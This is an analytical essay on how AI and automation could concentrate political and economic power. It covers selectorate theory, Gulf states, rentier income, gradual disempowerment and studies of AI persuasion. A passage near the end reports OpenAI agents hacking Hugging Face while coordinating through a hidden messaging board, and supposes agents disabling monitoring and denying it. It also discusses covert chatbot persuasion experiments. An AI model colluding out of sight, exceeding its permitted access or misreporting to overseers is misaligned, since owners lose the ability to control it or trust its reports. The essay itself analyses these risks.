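The purchases also helped the companies that made the software. Within two years of winning a first contract from police in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, a 49 per cent increase. Many of these were for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry at least, repression created demand for innovation, which weakens the hope that a government must give its people freedom in order to have an innovative economy.

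### How many people automated force needs

Drones have removed people from the cockpit faster than from the rest of the operation. In the early 2010s the US Air Force needed about 170 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. The small drones that Ukraine and Russia use in large numbers need far fewer, and some can steer themselves through the last part of an attack if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. But people still prepare, launch and repair them.

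One reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* thinks that politics will depend on which kind of weapon dominates. If it is a cheap drone flown by a skilled young engineer, governments will have to inspire a fairly large group of these engineers. If it is an advanced AI model, they will have to please a few hundred powerful people in technology and several thousand exceptional engineers. Software that lets a drone navigate by itself moves the world from the first case towards the second.

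Police robots have made less progress. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a robot, but officers operated it by remote control. In 2023 New York's police tested a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station, but human officers had to accompany it, and the police withdrew it after a few months. AI has improved a lot since then, but a robot that arrests people would have to climb stairs, move through crowds and restrain people who resist.

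An army can do without people only when machines also refuel, repair and manufacture its weapons, so the fourth step depends heavily on the first. But rulers could benefit long before then, because a mechanic who works hundreds of miles away and never sees a crowd is probably less likely to rebel than a conscript ordered to shoot at it.

The law on autonomous weapons mostly concerns war. The US Defense Department's January 2023 revision of its directive on them called for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot, and the department can rewrite its own directive. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3 for more talks, but its resolutions are not binding. Governments have mainly negotiated under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, whose amended text excludes riots and other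 internal disturbances. So even a strict treaty under that convention might not cover a government that sent armed robots against its own protesters.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned most police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for situations such as terrorist threats. The Act exempts military and national security uses.

### Whether machines could hold a hostile country

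The main objection to this line of thought is that governing a defeated population is harder than defeating it. A reader of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* argues that the difficult part of any occupation is persuading people to accept the government. Without their acceptance, a ruler can't get much out of a modern economy, even if drones can find them. Protesters can create the same problem at home, since a government that shoots them may have to occupy its own cities. The reader estimates that governments lose such struggles between 5 and 20 per cent of the time. The reader gives no data for this estimate, but the range includes the threshold of about 8 per cent in the earlier example, below which the owners could stop sharing.

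Another reader replies that rulers might stop caring whether people accept their rule. If robots do the work, a government needs mines, power stations and factories, and its machines only have to guard those. How far this is true depends on how much the economy still needs people. A ruler has a strong reason to negotiate if a general strike would cut output by 62 per cent, as in the earlier example of good but imperfect machines, but may decide to put up with the strike if the loss would be only 17 per cent.

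People who would gain nothing by striking can still turn to sabotage. The first reader insists that no number of robots could protect the mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace the people living nearby. Nigeria offers some support for this. Its government needed few local people to produce oil, but militants in the Niger Delta attacked pipelines and cut production so badly that in 2009 it offered them an amnesty and monthly payments. Sabotage gave them bargaining power that their labour never did, although the payments went to people who had taken up arms and not to everyone in the Delta. Equatorial Guinea's oil is mostly offshore, where it is harder to sabotage. Data centres and solar farms on land would be easier to attack, though machines could watch them far more closely than soldiers watched the Delta's pipelines.

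Both sides accept that a ruler who won't kill or expel large numbers of people will need some cooperation from them. A third reader suggests that the disagreement really depends on whether rulers would be willing to go that far. In the past, killing on that scale usually ruined the killer too. *The benevolence of the butcher* and its commenters observe that a modern state would collapse if it killed most of its people, unless it lived by extracting and selling natural resources. Full automation could put every state in the same position as those resource states.

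## Who would be protected, and whether the protection would last

The fifth step in the argument is that the rulers would share some of their income with a protected class, even though a ruler who needs neither workers nor soldiers could in principle keep everything. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of why rulers pay their supporters, but it explains a small circle of insiders better than a broad middle tier. The Gulf monarchies already have something like the three predicted tiers, although their middle tier consists largely of people whom private employers hardly need.

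### Why rulers pay supporters

Every ruler has needed people to pass on orders, guard the palace and collect money, and any of these people could back a rival. Selectorate theory, developed by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several colleagues, starts from this problem. Bueno de Mesquita (2000), in *Political Instability as a Source of Growth*, assumes that leaders care more about staying in office than about national welfare. The winning coalition is the group that keeps the leader in power, and the selectorate is everyone with some prospect of joining it. If enough coalition members defect and the leader can't quickly replace them, the leader loses power. In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly the whole electorate and the coalition is about half of it. In China, the selectorate includes tens of millions of Communist Party members, but the coalition is far smaller.

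A leader can reward the coalition with private goods or public goods. Private goods, such as government contracts, jobs for relatives and protection from the law, go only to coalition members. Public goods, such as fair courts and national defence, benefit everyone. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) models the leader's spending as pg + Wz, where g is the amount of public goods, p their price, W the number of people in the coalition and z the private goods each member receives. In the paper's worked version, a member values these goods at √g + √z, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. If the budget is fixed, coalition members most prefer to have a share W / (W + p) of it spent on public goods.

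The table applies this rule to a budget of 1,000,000 and a price of 1,000.

| People in the coalition | Share spent on public goods | Public goods for everyone | Private goods per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91% | 909 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 100 | 9% | 91 | 9,091 |
| 10 | 1% | 10 | 99,010 |

The leader is equally selfish in every row. People outside the coalition get only the public goods, so when the coalition shrinks from 10,000 people to ten, they lose 99 per cent of what they had. In the full model, public goods also make people more productive, which raises tax revenue and gives even a leader with few supporters some reason to provide them. AI that replaced workers would remove most of that reason.

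However, if AI also made the budget a hundred times larger and public goods cost no more than before, everyone would get 990 units in the bottom row, slightly more than in the top row today. A ruler with ten supporters could spend 1 per cent of an enormous income on the public and still leave people materially better off, but the public would have no means of asking for a larger share.

Coalition members are in a weaker position than the last column suggests. A rival can offer them a great deal today but can't promise to keep them on afterwards. In the model, a defector's chance of a lasting place under the new leader is W divided by the size of the selectorate. Suppose the selectorate has 100,000 members, and supporters give all future years together as much weight as the present one. A leader with 10,000 supporters must spend about 85 per cent of the budget to keep them loyal, while a leader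 with ten supporters must spend only about 25 per cent and can keep the rest.

The evidence for the theory is reasonable but not conclusive. In Bueno de Mesquita's data, autocrats stayed in office for an average of 6.7 years and democrats for 3.0. The argument about loyalty predicts this gap, but elections and term limits could also produce it. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that districts with smaller winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road building, while those with larger ones got better access to health care and electricity. Counting roads as a private good is debatable. Arena and Nicoletti object that the theory's core assumptions don't clearly predict that larger coalitions lead to more public goods. They think leaders may provide more club goods, which everyone in a defined group shares but outsiders can't use.

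When applied to AI, the theory implies less protection for the middle tier than step five requires. Once machines do the work and the policing, a ruler must keep the support only of people who could hand control of the machines to somebody else. They might be a few hundred engineers, commanders and relatives. Most doctors, landlords and small shareholders would not be among them. Jain's middle tier of 5 per cent would be about 17 million people in the United States, far more than any ruler would need. A tier that large could survive only for some other reason, such as elections that still mattered or the rulers' fear of its members.

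Even insiders would have reason to worry, since a leader gains from a smaller coalition. Its members usually resist a purge because none of them can be sure of surviving it, so a leader who wants one has to act by surprise. On 22 July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called together the government's leading figures and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters. Guards led the accused out one by one, and those who remained cheered. Of the 68, 22 were later executed.

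Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also find that how governments respond to revolutionary threats depends on where their revenue comes from. Those with revenue that needs little labour, such as oil money or foreign aid, tended to restrict freedoms and become more authoritarian, while those without it tended to democratise. This is compatible with the case of Oman, where Sultan Qaboos built schools but did not allow political parties. Supporters also seem to do worse over time. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer benefits of all kinds they provide, and the larger the share that is private rewards.

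### Citizens and migrants in the Gulf

The six Gulf monarchies are the closest existing equivalent of the predicted society. Ruling families, such as the Al Sabah in Kuwait and the Al Thani in Qatar, hold the throne and usually the ministries that control the police and the army. Citizens rank below them, and many have government jobs and generous benefits. Migrants do most of the work and have few rights. In 2022 they made up almost 55 per cent of the region's 56 million people, according to *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (De Bel-Air, 2025), a factsheet for the Gulf Labour Markets, Migration and Population programme (GLMM).

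The table's population figures for Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are De Bel-Air's estimates for 2022. The other population figures are later and come from GLMM's *GCC* (2026). The employment figures, also from GLMM, are for 2024, except Bahrain's, which are for 2023.

| Country | Foreigners in the population | Foreigners in the private sector |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 88% | 99% |
| United Arab Emirates | 87% | no data |
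| Kuwait | 68% | 96% |
| Bahrain | 53% | 82% |
| Saudi Arabia | 44% | 80% |
| Oman | 43% | 78% |

In early 2025 about 450,000 of the nearly three million people working in Kuwait were Kuwaitis, by GLMM's count. GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026) reports official figures showing that 80 per cent of Kuwaiti workers had public-sector jobs in June 2026. Across the Gulf, citizens hold 83.5 per cent of government jobs but 14.2 per cent of private ones, according to The Times Kuwait.

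The Migration Policy Institute points out that Gulf governments still class foreigners as temporary workers, however long they stay. Since July 2025, foreign employees of private companies in Kuwait have needed their employer's permission to leave the country, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. Bose's *Regulating Passport-Based Wage Differentials in the Gulf* describes hierarchies based on citizenship that affect skilled migrants' pay and freedom to change jobs, and that lead many of them to move on to North America.

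Qatar shows that a group can keep its privileges for decades without doing much of the economy's work. In 2024 its private sector had a labour force of almost 1.8 million, of whom about 10,000 were Qataris. Most companies could have run almost as usual without them, and Qatari citizens are among the most comfortable people in the world. But the Gulf's rulers need citizens to staff ministries and command troops, and they have to live among them. Citizens are also few enough to be cheap to support. Rulers would need citizens less if AI automated administration and the use of force. A country with 300 million citizens also could not support them as cheaply.

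Citizenship separates the Gulf's lower two tiers, which makes the comparison more hopeful than it first appears. In most rich democracies, the large majority of residents are citizens. If machines replaced the migrants and citizens kept their position, most people in those countries would be protected. The majority would end up at the bottom only if someone divided existing citizens into those who matter and those who don't. People in poorer countries such as Nepal would be worse off than under the Gulf system, because they would lose the wages that migrant workers send home.

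Governments can change who counts as a citizen, though. Since 2024 Kuwait has stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage. In 2024 its emir also suspended the elected parliament for up to four years. Governments can also run short of money. The IMF (2026) expects the Kuwaiti central government's deficit to rise from 8.7 per cent of national income in the 2025–26 financial year to 9.4 per cent in 2026–27, although the country still has large reserves.

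### Five sources of protected income

A protected class in an AI economy would probably combine several groups with little in common except that other people uphold their claims.

| Group | Where the income comes from | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Profits from models, chips and data centres | Seizure, heavy taxes or competition |
| Licensed professions | Laws that reserve tasks for qualified people | A change in the law, or customers who get round it |
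| Officials | Salaries, and power over permits and payments | Automation of their posts |
| Landowners | Sites and minerals that machines can't make | Land taxes or seizure |
| Clients of the powerful | Posts, gifts and access to a patron | The patron's death, fall or boredom |

Shareholders are the most obvious members of the protected group. Tholen (2026) argues in *From human capital to asset ownership* that AI is a new kind of rentier asset. Land and financial assets earn money for their owners without changing how anyone works. AI earns money for its owners, who charge for access to it, and also takes over tasks that used to require a graduate. Tholen argues that owners can charge because training the best models costs billions, customers rent the software and find it hard to switch, and companies keep their models and data secret.

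If Tholen is right, the owners of the underlying equipment are in the best position. Nvidia makes more than 80 per cent of high-performance AI chips, and a few companies run most of the cloud computing that everyone else rents. OpenAI and Anthropic collect rent from their users but also pay it to these suppliers. A doctor or an accountant who wanted to join the protected class by buying shares would have to guess which layer of the industry will keep its market power. An index fund removes the need to guess but misses companies that have not yet listed their shares.

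Tholen calls income a rent if it comes from controlling access to a scarce asset, whether or not the profit is unusually high. Strong competition between AI companies would make their shareholders less rich, but it would not restore graduates' bargaining power, because cheap models from competing companies can replace a junior analyst as well as a monopolist's model can, and probably sooner.

Tholen is mainly concerned about graduates. The share of American job advertisements that required a degree fell from 20.4 to 17.8 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and advertisements for entry-level jobs highly exposed to AI fell by more than 40 per cent between January 2023 and the middle of 2025. The first decline is small and began before ChatGPT appeared, and higher interest rates probably account for some of the second. Tholen's observation that qualifications still matter in regulated professions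 is easier to accept. Employers can use a degree only as evidence that someone can probably do the work, and that evidence is worth little once a machine can do it. A medical licence can keep its value even when the machine is better, because the law bars anyone without one from doing the work.

Legal protection lasts only while the law stays in force and customers can't get around it. In a scenario Hammond wrote for the Foundation for American Innovation, doctors and lawyers try to defend their privileges in the early 2030s and fail. Hammond compares them to taxi drivers. New York limited the number of cabs by selling permits called medallions, but Uber and its competitors got around the limit, and the taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 to 10 per cent in five years. A medallion that had cost more than $1 million in 2014 was worth less than $200,000 by 2020. Doctors' licences may protect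 them for longer, because the public trusts doctors more than taxi drivers and their mistakes can do more harm. But doctors might keep their jobs mainly so that a human can be held legally liable.

By contrast, technology is unlikely to destroy landowners' rents, because machines can't produce more of central London. Hammond imagines a society after 2040 in which almost everything except land and capital is abundant. But land can't be hidden or moved abroad, so it is the easiest of the five sources for a government to tax or take.

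Officials and personal clients depend most directly on the people above them. The part of an official's salary that exceeds the value of the work is a rent, and under full automation that would be nearly all of it. Rulers might still want people in some posts, as the Gulf monarchies do, because a government job is a convenient way to distribute money and gives the holder something to lose. Clients have no post or formal rule to protect them. A billionaire's paid companion or adviser has to remain agreeable and can't form a union.

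### Whether the owners could be next

So far the rulers and the largest owners have decided whom to protect. In June 2026 the software engineer Fernando Borretti argued in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (Borretti, 2026) that they would lose their places too. He assumes that machines can do all mental and physical work better and more cheaply than people. Society then resembles a pyramid, in which AI and robots at the base do the work, a thin layer of owners sits in the middle, and the state at the top enforces property rights.

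Borretti argues that the state would have no need for the owners. AI would manage their companies better than they could, and unlike the old aristocracy, they wouldn't provide officers for the army. In a serious war, the state would want their factories. The owners could sue, but nobody would depend on their work and they would have no troops. Borretti asks of Sam Altman what Stalin supposedly asked of the Pope: "How many divisions does he have?" The state would arrest the owners, change some entries in a database and put generals on the board, while the machines kept building missiles.

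The usual objection is that governments become poorer when they seize property, because people stop investing and working hard. Borretti replies that this is true only because people create the wealth, and that obedient machines would work equally hard for a new owner. He compares them to bees, which go back to work after someone takes the honey.

That reply is persuasive about the cost of seizing property, but it doesn't address whether a government would do it. Borretti himself says the crux is how much political power the rich have. When governments have seized property from rich owners, some have lost it for good and others have got it back. Russia's richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, went to prison in 2003, and most of his oil company ended up in state hands. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized America's steel mills to prevent a strike. Eight weeks later the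 Supreme Court ruled that he had no right to, and he gave them back, although neither the companies nor the Court had soldiers to force him.

Well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its designers intend, might enforce existing claims in the same way. Engineers could build the machines to recognise a transfer of shares only if a court had approved it, and to refuse orders from anyone who had seized a company illegally. Borretti assumes a different design, in which aligned AI would obey whoever appears in the database. If the machines followed the courts instead, property might be safer than it is today, because a machine can't be bribed or frightened into ignoring the law. The same machines could uphold a citizen's right to a pension. But they would protect whatever distribution of wealth existed when they were built, however unfair, and anyone who could change the law or the software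 could change whom they protected.

Loyal AI would also help owners avoid a gradual decline in their share of wealth. Many landed families lost ground in the Industrial Revolution without any confiscation, because new wealth came from factories that they didn't own or understand. If a group's share of all wealth shrinks by 1 per cent a year, it still has 37 per cent of its original share after a century. At 5 per cent a year, it has less than 1 per cent. Owners with highly capable and completely loyal AI advisers would not have to rely, as aristocrats did, on managers and partners who kept part of the gains.

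A government that seized the owners' wealth could use it to pay everyone if it still answered to voters. If it no longer answered to anyone, the result would be the despotic rentier state, with a smaller protected class than before.

Borretti then applies the same reasoning to the state. Presidents and generals sleep for eight hours and know a fraction of the information their AI systems can draw on. He argues that in a conflict, the state that leaves them out of more decisions has the advantage, so they eventually just choose from options the AI has drawn up. He is not reassured that democracies have tended to beat autocracies, because all of those governments were run by humans, and a democracy of apes would still lose to a human dictatorship.

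The last stage, in which machines reduce the generals to figureheads, needs a stronger assumption than the earlier ones. It assumes that the machines are not really under anyone's control, whereas the machines that hand the generals a factory are obedient. Borretti doubts that a vastly superior mind would serve people forever, and adds that even a kind one would leave them at its mercy. He may be right, but a leader who fears this outcome can choose to make decisions more slowly. Whether the delay is fatal depends on how close the leader's rivals are.

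### Ownership without control

In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the top tier could lose its influence without a war or a seizure of property. They first argue that institutions serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to function, which limits how far they can depart from what people want. Someone can reliably buy a cup of coffee because thousands of others earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and because the buyer has wages to spend.

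AI would weaken both kinds of influence. A company that has people check every important decision is slower than a competitor that trusts its AI, so it loses business or stops checking. Investors then own companies whose operations they can't follow. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people become richer while machines make a growing share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford even necessities while the economy grows rapidly.

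Something similar could happen to culture. Ideas have always needed human followers, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems also created and passed on ideas, a belief could spread however much harm it did to people. Attempts to repair one institution can also make people more dependent on another. For example, if the state taxes AI and supports everyone, people are protected from the market but depend completely on a state that no longer relies on them.

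All of this could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked, because the economy as a whole could still move somewhere that no owner had chosen. The main weakness in the reply that aligned AI would protect existing claims is that a claim to a company's profits is not the same as an ability to direct the company. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough, and that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

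The gradual disempowerment argument depends heavily on competition, which people can sometimes restrain. Airliners have been able to land themselves for decades, but airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit because regulators require it and every competitor bears the same cost. A government could likewise require human approval for large investments. Rival armies have no common regulator, so they would find it hardest to resist the pressure to remove people. That pressure would be weakest for a ruler with no serious competitors at home or abroad. The most concentrated form of power is therefore the least exposed to gradual disempowerment, so efforts to prevent one may make the other more likely.

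### How firmly owners control AI now

A recent failure at OpenAI suggests that even a company with exceptional expertise can't yet rely on its own systems. In July 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents used a secret messaging board to coordinate the attack, and that OpenAI did not know about it at the time. OpenAI later wrote that safeguards need to work as fast as the agents, and that it would slow the growth of the agents' capabilities when necessary. Its point about speed is close to Kulveit and colleagues' worry that people are too slow to supervise such systems.

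In this single incident, the agents did not take over the company, and OpenAI discovered what they had done and published a technical report. But an owner relies on monitoring to know whether the machines are obeying. If agents weakened that monitoring to finish a task and then denied it, the owner might not find out until much later. Such a failure may lead to an embarrassing report and a pause in work for a software company, but a ruler whose guards were machines might not get a chance to investigate.

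Engineers may well solve these problems, and the companies have strong commercial reasons to try. But a dynasty protected by automated guards would need the solution to hold for a very long time. Even a 1 per cent annual risk of permanently losing control would compound to about 39 per cent over fifty years.

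## How most people could keep their votes and lose their influence

Even if engineers solve the control problem and a small group can rely on its machines, the group would have little reason to abolish elections. Open dictatorship invites plots and sabotage, whereas people mostly obey a government they regard as lawful. The majority could therefore lose practical agency, the sixth step in the argument, without a coup or a new constitution. Parties would still campaign and judges would still enforce contracts, but elections would gradually decide less.

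### Income, rights and practical agency

Money, legal rights and practical power don't always go together. About a million British coal miners went on strike in 1912. They were poor, and roughly two fifths of British men still couldn't vote, but within about five weeks parliament had passed a law on minimum wages for their industry. Kuwaiti citizens are in nearly the opposite position, since they live comfortably but currently have no elected parliament.

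Laine has complained that readers confuse inequality with the loss of influence. In a note added to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the forum version of his essay, he explains that he worries less about inequality between people than about whether society could still change and whether people would keep any control over its direction.

An invented example shows how a well-fed majority could lose that control. In a country of 50 million adults, machines do almost all the work, and every adult gets £30,000 a year from the state, excellent medical advice and a vote. A party wins an election after promising to raise the payment by a tenth, at a cost of £150 billion a year, and to fund the rise by taxing the AI companies. The companies then produce contracts, signed by an earlier government, that fix their tax rate for thirty years, and a court correctly rules that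 they are valid. Parliament could cancel the contracts, but the same companies run the tax office, the power grid and the benefits system. The government no longer employs anyone who could take over, so ministers settle for a rise of 1 per cent.

Nobody has broken a law or rigged a vote. A disappointed citizen has no job to walk out of and little chance of moving abroad, because other countries don't need workers either. Starting a rival company would take more computing power than anyone on £30,000 can buy. The opposition party would face the same contracts.

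One test of practical agency is whether the outcome would change if most people wanted something different. In this country it would barely change. But as long as people are content with £30,000, polls will show that the government does what the public wants, and an observer could easily mistake this for democratic control.

Some of the conditions for such an outcome already exist. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI would have done less harm in the America of the 1950s, when taxes were more progressive and regulation was stronger. Wealth is now more concentrated than in the Gilded Age, and Krugman expects this to make AI's effects worse unless AI itself provokes a reaction against oligarchy. A political science paper, *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), adds that AI's need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased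 investment in fixed assets. This gives technology companies more reason to seek control over their regulators. A company that has spent billions on a data centre can't easily move it, so it cares a great deal about local rules. The data centre is also easier to tax because it is hard to move, provided the government is still willing to tax it.

### Losing the strike

The British miners got their law because the country ran on coal. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, argues that ordinary people have usually had to force such bargains on the powerful. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal under pressure from sit-down strikes and from populists such as Huey Long, who threatened something more radical. Britain's postwar welfare state followed mass mobilisation and decades of union organisation.

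AI companies are already proposing concessions that no one has forced them to make. OpenAI has proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots. Anthropic has suggested taxes on computing power and help for displaced workers. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* compares these plans to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun, and predicts that if AI puts large numbers of people out of work, voters will demand much more, such as bans on AI in whole industries.

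That prediction assumes that people negotiate while they still have something to withhold. Otherwise, a basic income would be safe only as long as votes alone could protect it. The essay advises the companies to concentrate on measuring job losses and leave the bargain to the people affected. This is sensible if displacement is slow, but riskier if workers lose bargaining power faster than the statistics arrive.

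### Losing the way up

Practical agency also includes the ability to change one's own position, which for most people without inherited wealth has meant earning more. In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham predicted that managers would replace capitalists as the ruling class. Milanović and Gilman argue in *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026) that managers did rise, but by becoming capitalists themselves.

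They call the resulting class "homoploutic", meaning rich from both work and capital. Its members are in the top tenth of Americans by pay, capital income and total income. About 30 per cent of the top income tenth qualifies, which is 3 per cent of the population. The share has grown since the early 1980s, while inequality has risen and children's chances of out-earning their parents have fallen. In Mexico it is below 1 per cent, because most owners of capital don't work for wages, and well-paid doctors and lawyers don't own enough property.

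In the American pattern, the same families hold the best jobs and the most shares. This has made it harder to reach the top, but people can still get there by saving from a high salary. A lawyer who saves £40,000 a year at a 5 per cent return has about £1.9 million after 25 years. If AI did the lawyer's work, people who had not already built wealth this way would lose the chance. Someone who saved a tenth of a £30,000 allowance each year at the same return would have £143,000 after 25 years, while an inherited £1.9 million would have grown to about £6.4 million.

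Able people with no prospects can be dangerous to rulers because they make good organisers. A careful elite might therefore admit a few of them through competitions or scholarships. Their visible success would make the system look fair, with little loss to anyone already at the top.

### What the job market showed in 2026

If AI were already closing that route, the first signs should appear among people looking for their first proper job, but the evidence so far is weak. The Irish Times' *Yes, AI could steal your job* (2026) reported in June that employers were firing and hiring few people, and few workers were quitting. Such a market protects people who have jobs but leaves few openings for anyone else, so unemployment can stay low even in a bad year for newcomers.

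Recent American graduates used to have a lower unemployment rate than other workers and now have a slightly higher one. The rates crossed in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared, and research cited in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* attributes the change mostly to the growing number of graduates. The fall in entry-level job advertisements that Tholen reports looks more alarming, but higher interest rates probably explain part of it.

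The economist Daron Acemoglu is also struck by how little has changed. He told Fortune in August that there was little evidence that AI had been widely adopted outside coding, and that employment in customer service, one of the occupations most exposed to AI, had hardly moved (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). But he takes seriously the work of Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who tracks possible AI job losses in payroll data.

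Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ far more than the data do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted unemployment of only 6 per cent in both 2030 and 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. The economists disagreed more about the economic effects of capable AI than about how capable AI would become.

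A Carnegie Endowment review (2026) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much office work within about a decade, the "patient" expect a gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that models' predictions of which occupations are vulnerable also differ widely, which may be why public opinion remains unsettled. Many people fear for their jobs, while a majority is optimistic about AI overall.

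A sudden change is still possible. AI has improved since the spring, and a company may need a year or two to reorganise around a new tool before it stops hiring. But the job market does not yet prove that an underclass is forming.

### Advice that people cannot check

People can also hand over decisions voluntarily. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in July with about 4,000 Americans. Some participants learned the recent inflation rate, some spent up to five minutes discussing inflation and their finances with an AI assistant, some did both, and the rest did neither. Participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less.

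The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. It left their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economics largely unchanged, so they were not much better able to judge the advice they had acted on.

Patients can follow a good doctor's advice without losing their freedom, but they can usually get a second opinion, and no doctor advises a hundred million people. Whoever decided what a widely used AI assistant recommended could affect the whole economy without passing a law. If the assistant persuaded every household to spend less in the same month, shops would sell less and some of those households would lose their incomes, even if the advice was right for each of them separately.

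Officials could end up like the generals in Borretti's scenario, who only choose from options that an AI has drawn up. If voters replaced a minister in that position, the successor could end up carrying out the same recommendations.

### How well AI changes minds

A government that could persuade voters of almost anything would hardly need to cheat in elections. The best evidence on AI's ability to persuade comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

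The table gives each group's effect compared with a neutral chat about something else, and the AI's lead over that group. The coached debaters faced the AI in a second experiment, so their row has a slightly different baseline.

| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
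| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of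 that partner's claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21p compared with a neutral chat, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7p. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper from the same research group, also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

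These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. No effect on donations remained after four and a half months. A single conversation can therefore influence a vote next week much more than a vote next year, unless somebody keeps repeating it.

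People also hold some views more firmly than others. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which chatbots moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 American election. Similar chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points.

### Getting people to listen

All of these participants had agreed to have a conversation, usually for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to ordinary life. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive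 conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. One likely reason for the difference is that people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, so the covert chatbot had few chances to argue. Velez and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a debate.

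This is reassuring only about one method on one topic. If every voter shifted one point in the same direction, the gap between two parties would still change by two points, which can decide a close election. But to cause such a shift, a company would have to reach every voter, keep its employees quiet and evade the tests researchers now run routinely.

Real campaigns provide similar evidence. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 American midterms. Republicans did about 90 per cent of the spending, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by around four points in key races. We can infer little about chatbots from this, since most of the money went on advertisements and many other things affect an election. One text-message campaign is more relevant because it used a chatbot. Only 1.7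 per cent of the voters it targeted answered, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 targeted.

Unwanted persuasion can also annoy people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment in the United States and Britain in which participants found outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it tried to persuade them.

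Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the main limit on AI persuasion is getting people's attention. He cites an estimate that AI costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign but would not give it control over the electorate.

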